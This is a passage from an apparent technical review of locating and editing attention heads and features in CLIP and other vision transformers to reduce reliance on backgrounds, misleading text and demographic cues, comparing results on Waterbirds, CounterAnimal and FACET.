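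| Ignore real text in the scene | CLIP ViT-B/16 | the same 300 | 54% | 86% |

Shah and colleagues also corrected individual mistakes. Disabling three filters changed one ResNet-50 prediction from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen". They could correct every misclassified image in ImageNet's validation set this way, each with its own edit, with a median drop in overall accuracy of at most 0.2%.

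The Waterbirds edit did not lower average accuracy. Its worst-group accuracy of 83% is close to the 84.6% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with group DRO, which needs background labels for the whole training set. COAR-EDIT used ten waterbirds on land as targets and ten images from the other groups as references. It also needed group labels for a validation set, because Shah and colleagues chose the number of filters to disable by checking worst-group accuracy on that set.

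CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs in which few blond people are men, so a network trained to recognise blond hair does badly on blond men. On CelebA, the edit raised average accuracy across the groups from 84% to 90% but lowered overall test accuracy by 5%. Shah and colleagues had added the blue square themselves to half of the training images of airplanes, and the network had learned to classify any image with the square as an airplane.

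The text edit is the only one made on a vision transformer. The test set has 180 images of household objects, with and without misleading words such as "taxi" or "twitter". CLIP classified 95% of the plain images correctly, so the edit recovered most, but not all, of the accuracy lost to real text. Shah and colleagues chose the 300 components from only 15 pairs of images, with and without added text. Because the images in each pair differ only in the text, any consistent difference in a component's score must come from the text. The Waterbirds targets and references differed in the bird as well as the background, so the scores could not separate the effects of bird and background as cleanly.

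The 300 components are 0.4% of the total and are spread over attention and MLP weights. The edit shows that much of CLIP's sensitivity to text can depend on a small set of weights. Other work on text attacks has tried to trace this sensitivity to particular heads, which the edit does not do.

### Removing the object or its surroundings

The scores so far measure how much a component affects the answer, whatever it responds to. To find heads that carry background information, Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *CIGMA*, combined the removal of heads with the removal of parts of the image. CIGMA stands for causal information-gain mechanistic attribution. It requires no training of the model and no outlines drawn by hand:

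1. Collect images that the model classifies correctly. By default, Maliha and Hougen use 40% of the correctly classified training images.
2. For each image, search for a small, smooth region that preserves the model's prediction when the average colour of the image replaces everything else. Count the top 35% of pixels as foreground and the rest as background.
3. Make one copy of the image without the foreground and another without the background, filling the gaps with the average colour.
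4. Measure how far each removal changes the model's predicted probabilities.
5. Disable each head in turn and measure again how much removing the background matters.
6. Rank the heads by how much their removal reduces the effect of the background, and disable the top 16.

The measure of change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ with their average $m$:

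$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, m) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac12 (p+q)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{m(y)}$. The Jensen–Shannon version is zero for identical distributions and at most $\log 2$, about 0.69. It takes in all the classes, so it can register a loss of confidence that does not change the answer. For image $i$, let FIG (foreground information gain) be the divergence caused by removing the foreground and BIG the divergence caused by removing the background. The share due to the background and the score of head $h$ over $N$ images are

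$$\mathrm{BIR}_i = \frac{\mathrm{BIG}_i}{\mathrm{FIG}_i + \mathrm{BIG}_i}, \qquad \mathrm{CIGMA}(h) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \mathrm{BIG}_i - \mathrm{BIG}_i^{(-h)} \right)$$

where $(-h)$ marks the value with head $h$ disabled. As an invented example, suppose a model gives a photograph a 90% probability of "waterbird". This falls to 60% without the background and to 70% without the bird. BIG is then 0.063 and FIG 0.032, so the background share (BIR) is 0.66. If one head is disabled, the probability is 85% with the background and 80% without it. BIG falls to 0.002, and the head scores 0.061 on this image.

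Each image needs about 250 forward passes to find the foreground, plus two for every head. A network with 384 heads therefore needs about 1,020 forward passes per image, as well as the backward passes used to find the foreground.

In *CIGMA*, Maliha and Hougen applied the method to three vision-language models (InternVL2-26B, LLaVA-1.6 and LLaVA-1.5-13B) on three sets of small images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet). Accuracy rose by 7.6 to 24.8 percentage points over the unmodified models, and reliance on the background fell by 79.5 to 88.1%. On Waterbirds, InternVL2-26B's accuracy rose from 68.9% to 86.2% on its worst group and from 87.4% to 91.8% on average. On CelebA hair colour, its worst-group accuracy rose from 62.4% to 84.7%. The ranking of heads changed little when the researchers drew different images, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94.

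These are very large gains for disabling 16 heads, and they are hard to reconcile with a result in the paper's supplement. Maliha and Hougen disabled the selected heads in the early, middle and late layers separately, which lowered the background share by 0.015, 0.035 and 0.018 respectively, and accuracy by 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2 points. The full edit left the background share at about 0.07. Given the reported percentage reductions, it must have started at 0.34 or more, so it fell by about four times the sum of the three separate falls. Backup between heads might explain the larger fall, but it is much harder to see how three small losses of accuracy could combine into a gain of at least 7.6 points.

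The definition of the foreground is also a problem, because the search keeps whatever preserves the model's own prediction. If a model uses the lake to recognise waterbirds, part of the lake may end up in the foreground, and a head that uses that part will appear to rely on the bird. The fixed share of 35% also means that the foreground must include some of the surroundings when the bird is small. Using the bird outlines included in Waterbirds would avoid both problems.

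The ranking uses only the change in BIG. If removing a head makes the model insensitive to the whole image, BIG also falls, so the head could rank high even though the model needs it to recognise the object. Comparing the change in FIG would identify such a head. The scores also come only from images the model classifies correctly, whereas Yeo and colleagues compare correct predictions with incorrect ones. A head can respond to the background in those images without causing any of the model's errors.

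### What to put in place of a removed head

Every method in this section must replace the component's output with something else. Zeros may be far from anything that later layers received in training, so the drop in accuracy may reflect the unfamiliar input as much as the missing information. Shah and colleagues, who used zeros, themselves describe ablation as a shift in the network's internal values rather than true removal.

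The clearest evidence of this problem in vision transformers comes from experiments on registers, extra positions that some models use to store information about the whole image. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) replaced the registers' contents after every layer and measured classification accuracy on ImageNet photographs. The table gives their results for two small models.

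| New contents of the registers | DINOv2 with registers | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.3% | 62.0% |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 25.4% |
| Average over many images | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| Random noise with the usual mean and variance | 67.0% | 62.0% |
| Contents taken from other images | 67.8% | 62.0% |

The other replacements show that DINOv3 needs only plausible values in its registers, not those of the current image. Testing with zeros alone would have suggested that it depends heavily on what the registers hold. These other replacements can still reveal information that matters. When Parodi and colleagues replaced the class token's values with the average, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as with zeros.

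Heads may be less sensitive to the choice between zeros and averages, as they were in Yeo and colleagues' tests on CLIP. But most of the heads in those tests were in the last few layers, with few later layers left to disturb. CIGMA also sets weights to zero in early and middle layers, so comparing zeros with averages would be more informative there. Kim and colleagues chose averages for this reason.

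An average is not automatically neutral either, because it depends on the images used to compute it. About 74% of the Waterbirds training images have a land background, so a background head's average over them would lean towards land, and mean ablation would push every image slightly towards "landbird". The balanced test set would give a more even average. Resample ablation inserts the head's output from a randomly chosen image. This uses only realistic values but brings in the other image's background, so it tests what happens when the head carries the wrong information instead of none. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes another option, optimal ablation, which inserts the constant that minimises the model's loss.

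Kousar and Zia measured how much accuracy a model loses from the disturbance of ablation alone. Replacing a block's output with its average adds some vector to the residual stream. For comparison, they added a vector of the same length at the same place, but with its entries shuffled so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. If the shuffled vector does as much damage, we can infer little about the block's content from the loss of accuracy. In their smallest MambaVision model, the two did almost equal damage on average. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, ablating an attention block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than adding the shuffled vector did, so the content clearly mattered there. They tested whole blocks, but the same control would work for a single head and would need only a few extra runs.

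The choice of replacement matters most when researchers keep a few components and replace all the others. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares zeros, averages and resampled values as replacements in language models. When the components behind a prediction were removed, the three replacements gave results within seven points of each other. Keeping only those components preserved the prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with averages and 3% with resampled values. Basile and colleagues' test of CLIP also kept only a few components, since it set all but 5% of the heads to zero. Its comparison between selected and random heads is more reliable evidence than the accuracy of either set, because both sets had the same replacement.

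## Editing the located heads, and what it does to reliance on background

After ranking the heads, researchers must decide how many to change, what to replace their output with, and whether to strengthen the heads that carry class-relevant information as well as removing those that carry spurious information. On Waterbirds, these choices and the details of the test can change the result by ten points or more, even when two teams use the same ranking method on the same model.

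### From a ranking to an edit

| Work | Parts removed | Replacement | Strengthens other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandelsman and colleagues | Every late head that a person labelled as geolocation or image location | Average output | No |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | The ten components most associated with location and not with birds | Average over Waterbirds | No |
| Yeo and colleagues | Every spurious head above the vote threshold | Average over the dataset | Yes, the class heads |
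| Gentile and colleagues | Single directions inside heads that a language model rates as background | Zero | No |

Choosing a fixed number of components is simple, but the number doesn't depend on how many carry the cue. Ten components are 15% of the 65 that Balasubramanian and colleagues separate in a Base model, but only 6% of the 156 in MaxViT. Labelling components by hand lets the number vary with the model, but the result depends on who does the labelling. In the ViT-L/14, the vote threshold selects one spurious head and two class heads.

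Gandelsman et al. and Yeo et al. change only the heads' direct contributions to the image vector, so any effect a removed head had through later layers remains. The advantage is that once the contributions are saved, they can try a different set of heads without running the network again. Gentile et al. instead edit the weights, which removes a direction at every position and from the input to later layers.

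### Strengthening the class heads

Locate-Then-Correct has two operations. The first is mean ablation of the spurious heads. The second, which Yeo and colleagues call knowledge injection, increases the part of each class head's output that separates the two classes:

1. Ask a language model (GPT-4o) to list true visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, as pairs of short phrases.
2. Turn each pair of phrases $s_y$ and $s_{\bar y}$ into a direction, by subtracting their text vectors and scaling the result to length 1.
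3. Project each class head's output $z$ onto that direction and add the projection back to $z$.
4. Repeat step 3 for every pair.

With $f_T$ for CLIP's text encoder and its projection, the formulas are

$$u_i = \frac{f_T(s_y) - f_T(s_{\bar y})}{\lVert f_T(s_y) - f_T(s_{\bar y})\rVert}, \qquad z \leftarrow z + u_i\,\frac{\langle z, u_i\rangle}{\langle u_i, u_i\rangle}$$

The preprint gives "water background" and "land background" as examples of the phrases, which would strengthen reliance on background. This is probably a mistake, since the prompt in its appendix specifies true visual differences between the birds.

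Each update doubles the head's component along $u_i$ and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. In the made-up network from earlier, the image shows a waterbird on land, head A responds to the bird and adds (3, 1), and the class difference is (0.2, −0.2). If one pair of phrases gives a direction parallel to that difference, $u = (0.707, -0.707)$, then $\langle z, u\rangle = 1.414$, the update adds (1, −1), and head A's output becomes (4, 0). Its contribution towards "waterbird" rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

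| Edit | Head A (bird) | Head B | MLP | Total margin for "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Average out head B | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Strengthen head A | +0.8 | −0.6 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Both | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

The operation contains no information about an image's correct class. If head A's output were (1, 3), which favours "landbird", the same update would change it to (0, 4) and double the push towards "landbird". Knowledge injection therefore helps when the class heads are usually right, but makes predictions worse for birds they get wrong.

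The strength of the edit also depends on the list of phrases. Each update doubles a head's component along one phrase pair's direction, and the updates run one after another. Three pairs with the same direction would therefore multiply one component by eight, while three pairs at right angles would double each of three components. Yeo and colleagues tested three sets of phrases. Mean worst-group accuracy was 73.6% in the ViT-B/16, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, and 66.7% in the ViT-H/14, with a standard deviation of 5.5. Their headline figure for the ViT-H/14, 71.3%, is 4.6 points above that mean.

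### Results of removing components

The next table covers the two papers that only remove components. The CLIP models are all from OpenCLIP.

| Work and model | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandelsman and colleagues, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | 57.5% | 76.7% | 83.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | 72.9% | 73.1% | 84.2% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | 43.3% | 77.0% | 84.1% |
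| Balasubramanian and colleagues, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 50.7% | 74.4% | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| DeiT | 73.3% | 81.5% | 87.4% | 91.3% |
| DINO | 80.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 93.8% |
| DINOv2 | 96.7% | 97.8% | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Swin | 83.4% | 87.1% | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| MaxViT | 77.7% | 81.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |

Worst-group and average accuracy both rose in all nine cases, but the studies calculate the average differently. Gandelsman and colleagues average over all test images, most of which show landbirds, while Balasubramanian and colleagues weight the four groups equally.

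The edit reduced the ViT-H/14's reliance on the background, although its worst-group accuracy stayed low because the model still tended to predict "landbird" on any background. Before the edit, accuracy was 25 points lower for landbirds on water than on land, and 33 points lower for waterbirds on land than on water. Afterwards the gaps were 10 and 19 points. However, the edit also lowered accuracy on waterbirds over water from 69.8% to 62.3%. In the ViT-L/14, the gap fell from 47 points to 22 for landbirds and from 27 to 14 for waterbirds, with almost no loss of accuracy for birds on matching backgrounds. Removing the location heads thus about halved that model's reliance on the background.

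In Balasubramanian and colleagues' version of the test, the edit brought CLIP's accuracy on the four groups much closer together, partly by lowering it on the groups where bird and background match. Accuracy rose from 50.7% to 74.6% on waterbirds over land and from 53.4% to 74.4% on landbirds over water. It fell from 92.0% to 81.4% on waterbirds over water and from 94.8% to 85.7% on landbirds over land. Some of this loss is expected, since a water background had been helping the model recognise waterbirds. The edited model would do worse than the original in a setting where most waterbirds are on water.

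Averaging out ten components raised worst-group accuracy by 8 points in DeiT and 11 in DINO, more than one might have predicted given the redundancy in models trained on ImageNet. Swin and MaxViT, where ten components are a smaller share of the total, gained less than four points each. DINOv2 had almost no reliance on background to correct.

### Locate-Then-Correct and its rivals

Yeo and colleagues compared their method with three others that need no training. The first removes hand-labelled TEXTSPAN heads. Roboshot, by Adila and colleagues, applies the same kind of projection to the whole image vector, removing directions that a language model lists as harmful and amplifying those it lists as helpful. Ortho-Cali, by Chuang and colleagues, changes the text vectors so that prompts naming the same class with different backgrounds have similar vectors.

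They also tested methods that train a small classifier on CLIP's image vectors. JTT (Just Train Twice, by Liu and colleagues) normally trains one model to find difficult examples, then trains a second with extra weight on those examples. Yeo and colleagues used CLIP's own predictions instead of a first model to pick out the conflicting images, and gave those images about 100 times the usual weight (90 times for the ViT-H/14). Contrastive adapters, by Zhang and Ré, are small modules trained for the same purpose. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

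| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 49.7% (72.1%) | 44.5% (72.3%) | 50.3% (69.5%) |
| TEXTSPAN heads removed | 62.3% (76.7%) | 61.8% (78.5%) | 58.7% (71.5%) |
| Ortho-Cali | 68.1% (73.3%) | 73.3% (78.6%) | 18.1% (41.9%) |
| Roboshot | 57.5% (63.0%) | 70.5% (79.0%) | 60.7% (71.6%) |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 73.3% (74.6%) | 74.6% (84.1%) | 71.3% (74.9%) |
| Ordinary training of a classifier | 35.2% (78.5%) | 62.5% (86.3%) | 56.2% (85.2%) |
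| Contrastive adapters | 83.2% (86.9%) | 83.7% (89.3%) | 87.5% (91.3%) |
| JTT | 72.3% (87.2%) | 81.6% (90.9%) | 85.7% (91.4%) |
| JTT with Locate-Then-Correct | 86.4% (91.2%) | 89.6% (92.6%) | 89.1% (92.8%) |

Locate-Then-Correct has the best worst-group accuracy of the training-free methods at each model size, beating the next best by 5.2 points with ViT-B/16, 1.3 with ViT-L/14 and 10.6 with ViT-H/14. The gain of more than 50% over training-free baselines stated in the abstract of *Locate then Correct* cannot refer to these margins.

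The comparison also somewhat favours the method, because it is the only one that uses true background labels. When it used CLIP's predicted backgrounds instead, it still led in the two larger models but scored below both Ortho-Cali and TEXTSPAN in the ViT-B/16.

Anyone with the bird labels the method needs could also train a classifier, which works better. Contrastive adapters beat the training-free edit by 9 to 16 points. The edit is still useful after training. It raised JTT's worst-group accuracy by 14.1 points on the smallest model, 8.0 on the middle one and 3.4 on the largest. Ordinary training, which gives no extra weight to conflicting images, left the ViT-B/16 less accurate on its worst group than the model with no training.

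### One method, three results

In the ViT-L/14, removing TEXTSPAN's location heads raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 72.9% in the original paper and from 44.5% to 61.8% in Yeo and colleagues' rerun. Gentile and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with zeros instead of averages, and accuracy rose from 47.9% to 68.0%. The differences in starting accuracy explain little of the spread in results. The choice of heads may explain more because, as Yeo and colleagues note, people can disagree about which lists of sentences describe a location.

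The 11-point range in TEXTSPAN's results on this model is nearly as wide as Locate-Then-Correct's 12.8-point lead over it in the table above. Against the original TEXTSPAN result, the lead shrinks to 1.7 points of worst-group accuracy, and the average accuracies are nearly equal (84.1% and 84.2%), so it is not clear that the newer method is better on this model.

Even the scores of unedited models differ between papers. OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 scores 37.2% before editing in one paper and 50.3% in another, possibly because of different text templates, which can shift the balance between the two classes.

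Balasubramanian and colleagues also regenerated the Waterbirds dataset, discarding background photographs that already contained birds. In the original dataset, a landbird may be pasted onto a lake with ducks on it, so "waterbird" is a reasonable answer but is counted as wrong. Editing the background heads could not correct such an error. The 74.4% that Balasubramanian and colleagues report for the ViT-B/16, compared with 57.5% for Gandelsman and colleagues, may therefore reflect cleaner images as well as a better choice of components.

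### Random heads

Removing heads might help for reasons unrelated to their roles, so Gandelsman and colleagues removed ten random heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best result. The table compares the changes in worst-group accuracy.

| Model | Change with the best random removal | Change with the location heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +6.7 points | +11.9 points |
| ViT-L/14 | +10.0 points | +25.2 points |
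| ViT-H/14 | −0.2 points | +6.1 points |

Removing the best random draw of heads raised the ViT-L/14 to 57.7%, a rise equal to 40% of the gain from removing the location heads. In the ViT-B/16, it produced more than half of the gain. Removing the location heads therefore beats random removal by 5 to 15 points, whereas it beats the unedited model by 6 to 25.

Taking the best of five random draws is a strict control, because some draws will include location heads. If six of the 64 late heads carry location and the random heads come from those 64, a draw of ten includes at least one of the six about two times in three, and the best of five draws probably included several. Part of the gain from editing random heads may therefore come from editing location heads, as it does in the deliberate edit. Gentile and colleagues instead averaged over random draws and found no gain. When they removed as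 many random directions inside heads as their own method had removed, worst-group accuracy averaged 45.1% over five runs, slightly below the unedited 47.9%.

Balasubramanian and colleagues report only the accuracies before and after their edit. Their gains of 4 to 8 points in Swin, MaxViT and DeiT are hard to judge without a comparison to random removal, which has produced changes of that size in CLIP.

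### Each operation alone

Yeo and colleagues separated the two operations and also applied both of them to random heads.

| Worst-group accuracy | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Spurious heads averaged out | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Class heads strengthened | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Both | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |
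| Whole image vector strengthened | 45.6% | 45.2% | 42.8% |

Most of the gain comes from strengthening the class heads. After that, averaging out the spurious heads adds 6.0 points in the ViT-B/16 and less than two in the larger models. This is surprising for a method whose main idea is to find the heads behind the errors. In the ViT-L/14, removing the head with the most votes on wrong answers raised accuracy by only 7.3 points, less than the best random draw achieved in Gandelsman and colleagues' experiment on the same architecture.

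The vote count may be the reason, because it includes only the strongest head for each image. If several heads carry the background, the edit leaves in place those that usually rank second. Strengthening the class heads counteracts all the background heads, including unidentified ones.

Strengthening a random head doubles its contribution along the bird directions, and for many heads that contribution comes from the background. The drop to 15.2% in the ViT-L/14 shows that injecting into the wrong heads does great harm, but it doesn't show the effect of removing one random head by averaging it out.

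The last row is a better control because it applies the same text directions to the whole image vector instead of the class heads. This gave no useful gain in any model. The made-up network suggests why. Its whole image vector is (6, 6.5), with a margin of −0.1 for "waterbird". Strengthening it along the same $u$ gives (5.75, 6.75) and a margin of −0.2. The edit doubles the margin but keeps its sign, so the answer stays the same. Only editing some heads and not others can change the balance between the bird and the background. The measured accuracies changed slightly, presumably because real text directions are not exactly parallel to the class difference.

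### CounterAnimal

Waterbirds is an easy setting for these methods because it has only two classes and its birds are pasted onto backgrounds. CounterAnimal uses real photographs, and the model has to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A photograph of a polar bear, for example, is in the easy set if the background is snow and in the hard set if it is grass. The table gives the accuracy Yeo and colleagues measured on the 5,926 images in the hard set.

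| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 54.8% | 66.1% | 72.7% |
| TEXTSPAN heads removed | 52.6% | 62.5% | 71.4% |
| Ortho-Cali | 52.9% | 60.0% | 70.4% |
| Roboshot | 53.5% | 65.8% | 72.1% |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 55.2% | 66.3% | 73.8% |

Locate-Then-Correct was the only method that did not make the models worse, but it improved them by 0.4, 0.2 and 1.1 points. For the ViT-L/14, the gain amounts to about a dozen photographs. The gap of 15 to 21 points between the easy and hard sets hardly changed.

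One possible explanation for the difference from Waterbirds is that the spurious heads reused from that dataset encode an association between water and waterbirds, which need not carry over to snow and polar bears. A search on CounterAnimal itself might find other heads.

Knowledge injection is also harder with many classes, because it needs a pair of classes to contrast. Yeo and colleagues used the easy set to find the class that CLIP most often confuses with each animal, for example "arctic fox" for "polar bear". For a new image, they look up the predicted class in this list and use the phrases for that pair. If CLIP mistakes a polar bear for a seal, the lookup may still lead to polar bear, but the phrases then describe how a polar bear differs from an arctic fox, which will not help much in telling it from a seal.

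The hard set may also be hard for reasons other than background. On Waterbirds, the same kinds of bird cutout appear on both backgrounds, so a fall in accuracy must come mostly from the background. But photographs of polar bears on grass could also differ from those on snow in distance, pose or lighting, and an edit that removed all reliance on background would not fix errors caused by those differences. Nobody has measured how much of the 15 to 21 points is due to background alone, so we don't know how much an edit could gain at most.

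Editing can improve accuracy on natural photographs. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) reports an edit that raised accuracy on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, from 6.23% to a still low 18.8%. The method does not locate heads, and instead divides CLIP's final image vector into concepts and rebuilds the vector without the spurious ones.

### Units smaller than a head

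Removing a whole head removes every direction in which it writes, though only some of them may concern the background. Gentile and colleagues tested whether removing individual directions works better. They used SITH to describe each of the 4,096 directions in the last four layers of the ViT-L/14 with five concepts. They then had a language model (GPT-5-mini) rate from 1 to 5 how closely each description relates to background or location, and set every direction rated 3 or higher to zero.

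Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, and overall accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7%. Replacing whole TEXTSPAN heads with zeros gave 68.0% and 81.8%, slightly less than the finer edit. The original whole-head edit, which used averages instead of zeros, did better than both, at 72.9% and 84.2%. SITH's clearer advantage is that it needs no images and no person to read the lists. Gentile and colleagues also used it to amplify directions related to a task's class names, a weight-based method similar to knowledge injection. This raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points on three datasets of flowers, aircraft and textures.

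*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives up heads altogether and edits features of the residual stream. It finds them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the others to zero, so only $k$ features describe each vector. A feature in the residual stream can combine the outputs of several heads and MLPs, which makes it a natural unit when the cue is spread over many heads.

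The researchers looked at seven ImageNet classes with known spurious cues. For each class, they took one image containing the cue and traced the three most important features in each layer, working backwards from the class logit. A person then picked out the spurious feature. For "freight car", a late feature for the whole object drew on features for wheels, containers and graffiti, and the graffiti feature was the spurious one to disable.

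The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the class score separates images of the real object from images that show only the cue, such as graffiti without a freight car. It is the probability that a random image of the object scores higher than a random image of the cue. Disabling one feature per class raised the mean AUC from 0.854 to 0.904. SpuFix, a method that analyses all the training images of each class, reached 0.917. ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%, but this is a weak check on side effects because each class supplies only 0.1% of the images.

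This result is encouraging for natural photographs and many classes, the conditions under which editing heads achieved little on CounterAnimal. But a higher AUC means that graffiti alone is less likely to outscore a real freight car, whereas CounterAnimal measures whether the model recognises an animal when the usual background is missing. An edit can raise the AUC without improving that recognition. The study also doesn't compare its edit with removing whole heads.

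Editing smaller units does not guarantee a better result. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) compared two kinds of feature in a CLIP ViT-B/32 with a trained linear classifier. Disabling features from a sparse autoencoder raised accuracy on waterbirds on land by 5%, while disabling features from cross-layer transcoders raised it by 23%. Cross-layer transcoders are trained to reproduce the computation between layers, not just the vectors at one layer. The comparison covers only waterbirds on land and landbirds on land. Without results for landbirds on water, part of the gain may have come from a general shift towards predicting "waterbird".

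### Whether location predicts the best place to edit

There is good evidence that location matters for strengthening. The same text directions raised the ViT-L/14 to 72.9% when applied to the two located class heads, but had almost no effect when applied to the whole image vector. A wrong location can also do a lot of damage, as in the ViT-B/16, which fell to 15% after the full-dataset search confused the two kinds of head.

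The evidence is weaker for removal. If the heads behind the errors were the best ones to remove, removing the heads chosen by vote counting should work better than removing the hand-labelled heads, whose sentences describe places. In Yeo and colleagues' own experiments, vote counting and hand labelling gave 62.5% and 62.3% in the ViT-B/16, and 60.5% and 58.7% in the ViT-H/14. In the ViT-L/14, hand labelling did better by ten points. The two methods removed different numbers of heads, so these results do not show that hand labelling is the better guide, but they do not support vote counting either.

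Edits can also work well without locating anything inside the network. Ortho-Cali changes only the text vectors and came within 1.3 points of Locate-Then-Correct on ViT-L/14, although it failed badly on ViT-H/14. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* reports a worst-group gain of 22.6% on Waterbirds from editing the final vector. Much of the background seems to remain separable from the bird even after the heads' outputs are added together.

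A direct test would be to average out each of the 64 late heads in turn, record the change in worst-group accuracy, and compare the resulting ranking with those from vote counts, text labels and location scores. This would take little compute, since with direct contributions it requires only 64 new sums per image. Lin and colleagues do something similar in their search for harmful heads, which chooses groups of heads by the effect of the edit itself. The search doesn't require knowing what a head does, but it needs data from the task, and its choices may not carry over to another task.

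## Gender and age in CLIP's attention heads

In Waterbirds the misleading cue is the background, so an experimenter can replace it and leave the bird unchanged. Gender and age belong to the person in the photograph, and the clothing and posture that suggest them may also help identify the person's job. Researchers therefore compare CLIP's answers for men and women who do the same work. For gender, unlike backgrounds, the same heads carry both the cue and its association with the class, so removing gender's association with occupation from these heads also removes some of CLIP's information about gender. Yeo and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because a background usually fills much more of the image.

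A fairness audit from March 2026 searched for such heads in a CLIP ViT-L/14. It used FACET, a benchmark of photographs of people labeled by occupation, gender and age, but excluded ten classes that describe a temporary state or activity, such as "patient" and "runner". The remaining 42 occupations had 25,416 images, on which CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was 64.30%.

### Finding candidate heads

The auditors looked for heads whose typical output for an occupation points towards a demographic group:

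1. Average the text vectors of several phrases for each occupation (for "doctor", these include "physician" and "MD"). Do the same for six groups: male, female, non-binary, young, middle-aged and older.
2. For each head and each occupation, average the head's direct contribution over all photographs of that occupation.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between this average and the text vectors for the occupation and the six groups.
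4. Keep the head if it passes two thresholds for at least one occupation.

Write $S_{\text{occ}}$ for the similarity to the occupation, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ for the largest and second-largest similarities to the groups, ignoring sign. The thresholds are

$$|S_1| - |S_2| > \tau_{\text{gap}}, \qquad |S_{\text{occ}}| > \tau_{\text{occ}}$$

Suppose $\tau_{\text{gap}}$ is 0.05 and $\tau_{\text{occ}}$ is 0.08. A head whose average output for pilots has a similarity of 0.14 to "male", 0.06 to "female" and 0.10 to "pilot" passes both thresholds. If its similarity to "female" were 0.13, the gap would be only 0.01 and the head would fail $\tau_{\text{gap}}$, because it would be responding to people in general. $\tau_{\text{occ}}$ excludes heads with almost no connection to the occupation.

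Averaging over men and women can hide a gender head. If a head writes "man" for men and "woman" for women, the two may cancel in an occupation with similar numbers of each, such as doctors in FACET (180 men and 179 women). Such a head can pass both thresholds only in an occupation where one gender dominates. The average also includes whatever the head adds to every image, which mean ablation leaves in place, so a head can pass both thresholds even if ablating it changes nothing.

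As a separate check, the auditors added the 42 occupations and six groups to TEXTSPAN's pool of sentences and looked at the top 20 descriptions for each head. The descriptions for L23H4 included "A photo of a woman" and one for male gender.

### Cramér's V

To measure bias, the auditors made a table for each true occupation, with a row for each gender and a column for each occupation that CLIP predicted. Cramér's V measures how strongly the rows and columns are related:

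$$\chi^2 = \sum_{g,k} \frac{(O_{gk} - E_{gk})^2}{E_{gk}}, \qquad E_{gk} = \frac{R_g C_k}{N}, \qquad V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\,(\min(G,K) - 1)}}$$

$O_{gk}$ is the number of people of gender $g$ whom CLIP assigned to occupation $k$, and $E_{gk}$ is the number expected if gender made no difference. $R_g$ and $C_k$ are the row and column totals, $N$ is the number of people, and $G$ and $K$ are the numbers of rows and columns. V ranges from 0, when CLIP predicts the same distribution of occupations for both genders, to 1, when each predicted occupation contains only one gender.

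CLIP labelled 67 of the male doctors in FACET as doctors, 71 as nurses and 42 as something else. It labelled 24 of the female doctors as doctors, 140 as nurses and 15 as something else. If gender made no difference, it would have labelled about 46 men and 45 women as doctors. These three categories give $\chi^2 \approx 55.7$ and $V = \sqrt{55.7/359} \approx 0.39$. The auditors treated each predicted occupation as a separate category and obtained $V = 0.399$.

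V does not depend on which answer is correct. It would be zero if CLIP labelled every doctor a nurse, so a fall in V is an improvement only if accuracy does not fall too.

The auditors required at least 20 images of each group in an occupation. This excluded non-binary people, who appear in only 55 images. After a correction for testing 42 occupations, CLIP's predictions differed significantly by gender in 19 and by age in 7.

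### Four gender heads and three age heads

The search selected four gender heads and three age heads, all in the last three layers. The auditors replaced these heads' direct contributions with averages. For comparison, they did the same to ten random sets with the same number of heads from the same layers. V in the next table is an average over the occupations with significant differences.

| Attribute | V, unedited | V, selected heads averaged out | V, random heads averaged out | Accuracy, selected heads | Accuracy, random heads |
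|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.381 | 0.362 | 0.381 | 64.72% | 64.16% |
| Age | 0.224 | 0.222 | 0.226 | 64.50% | 63.87% |

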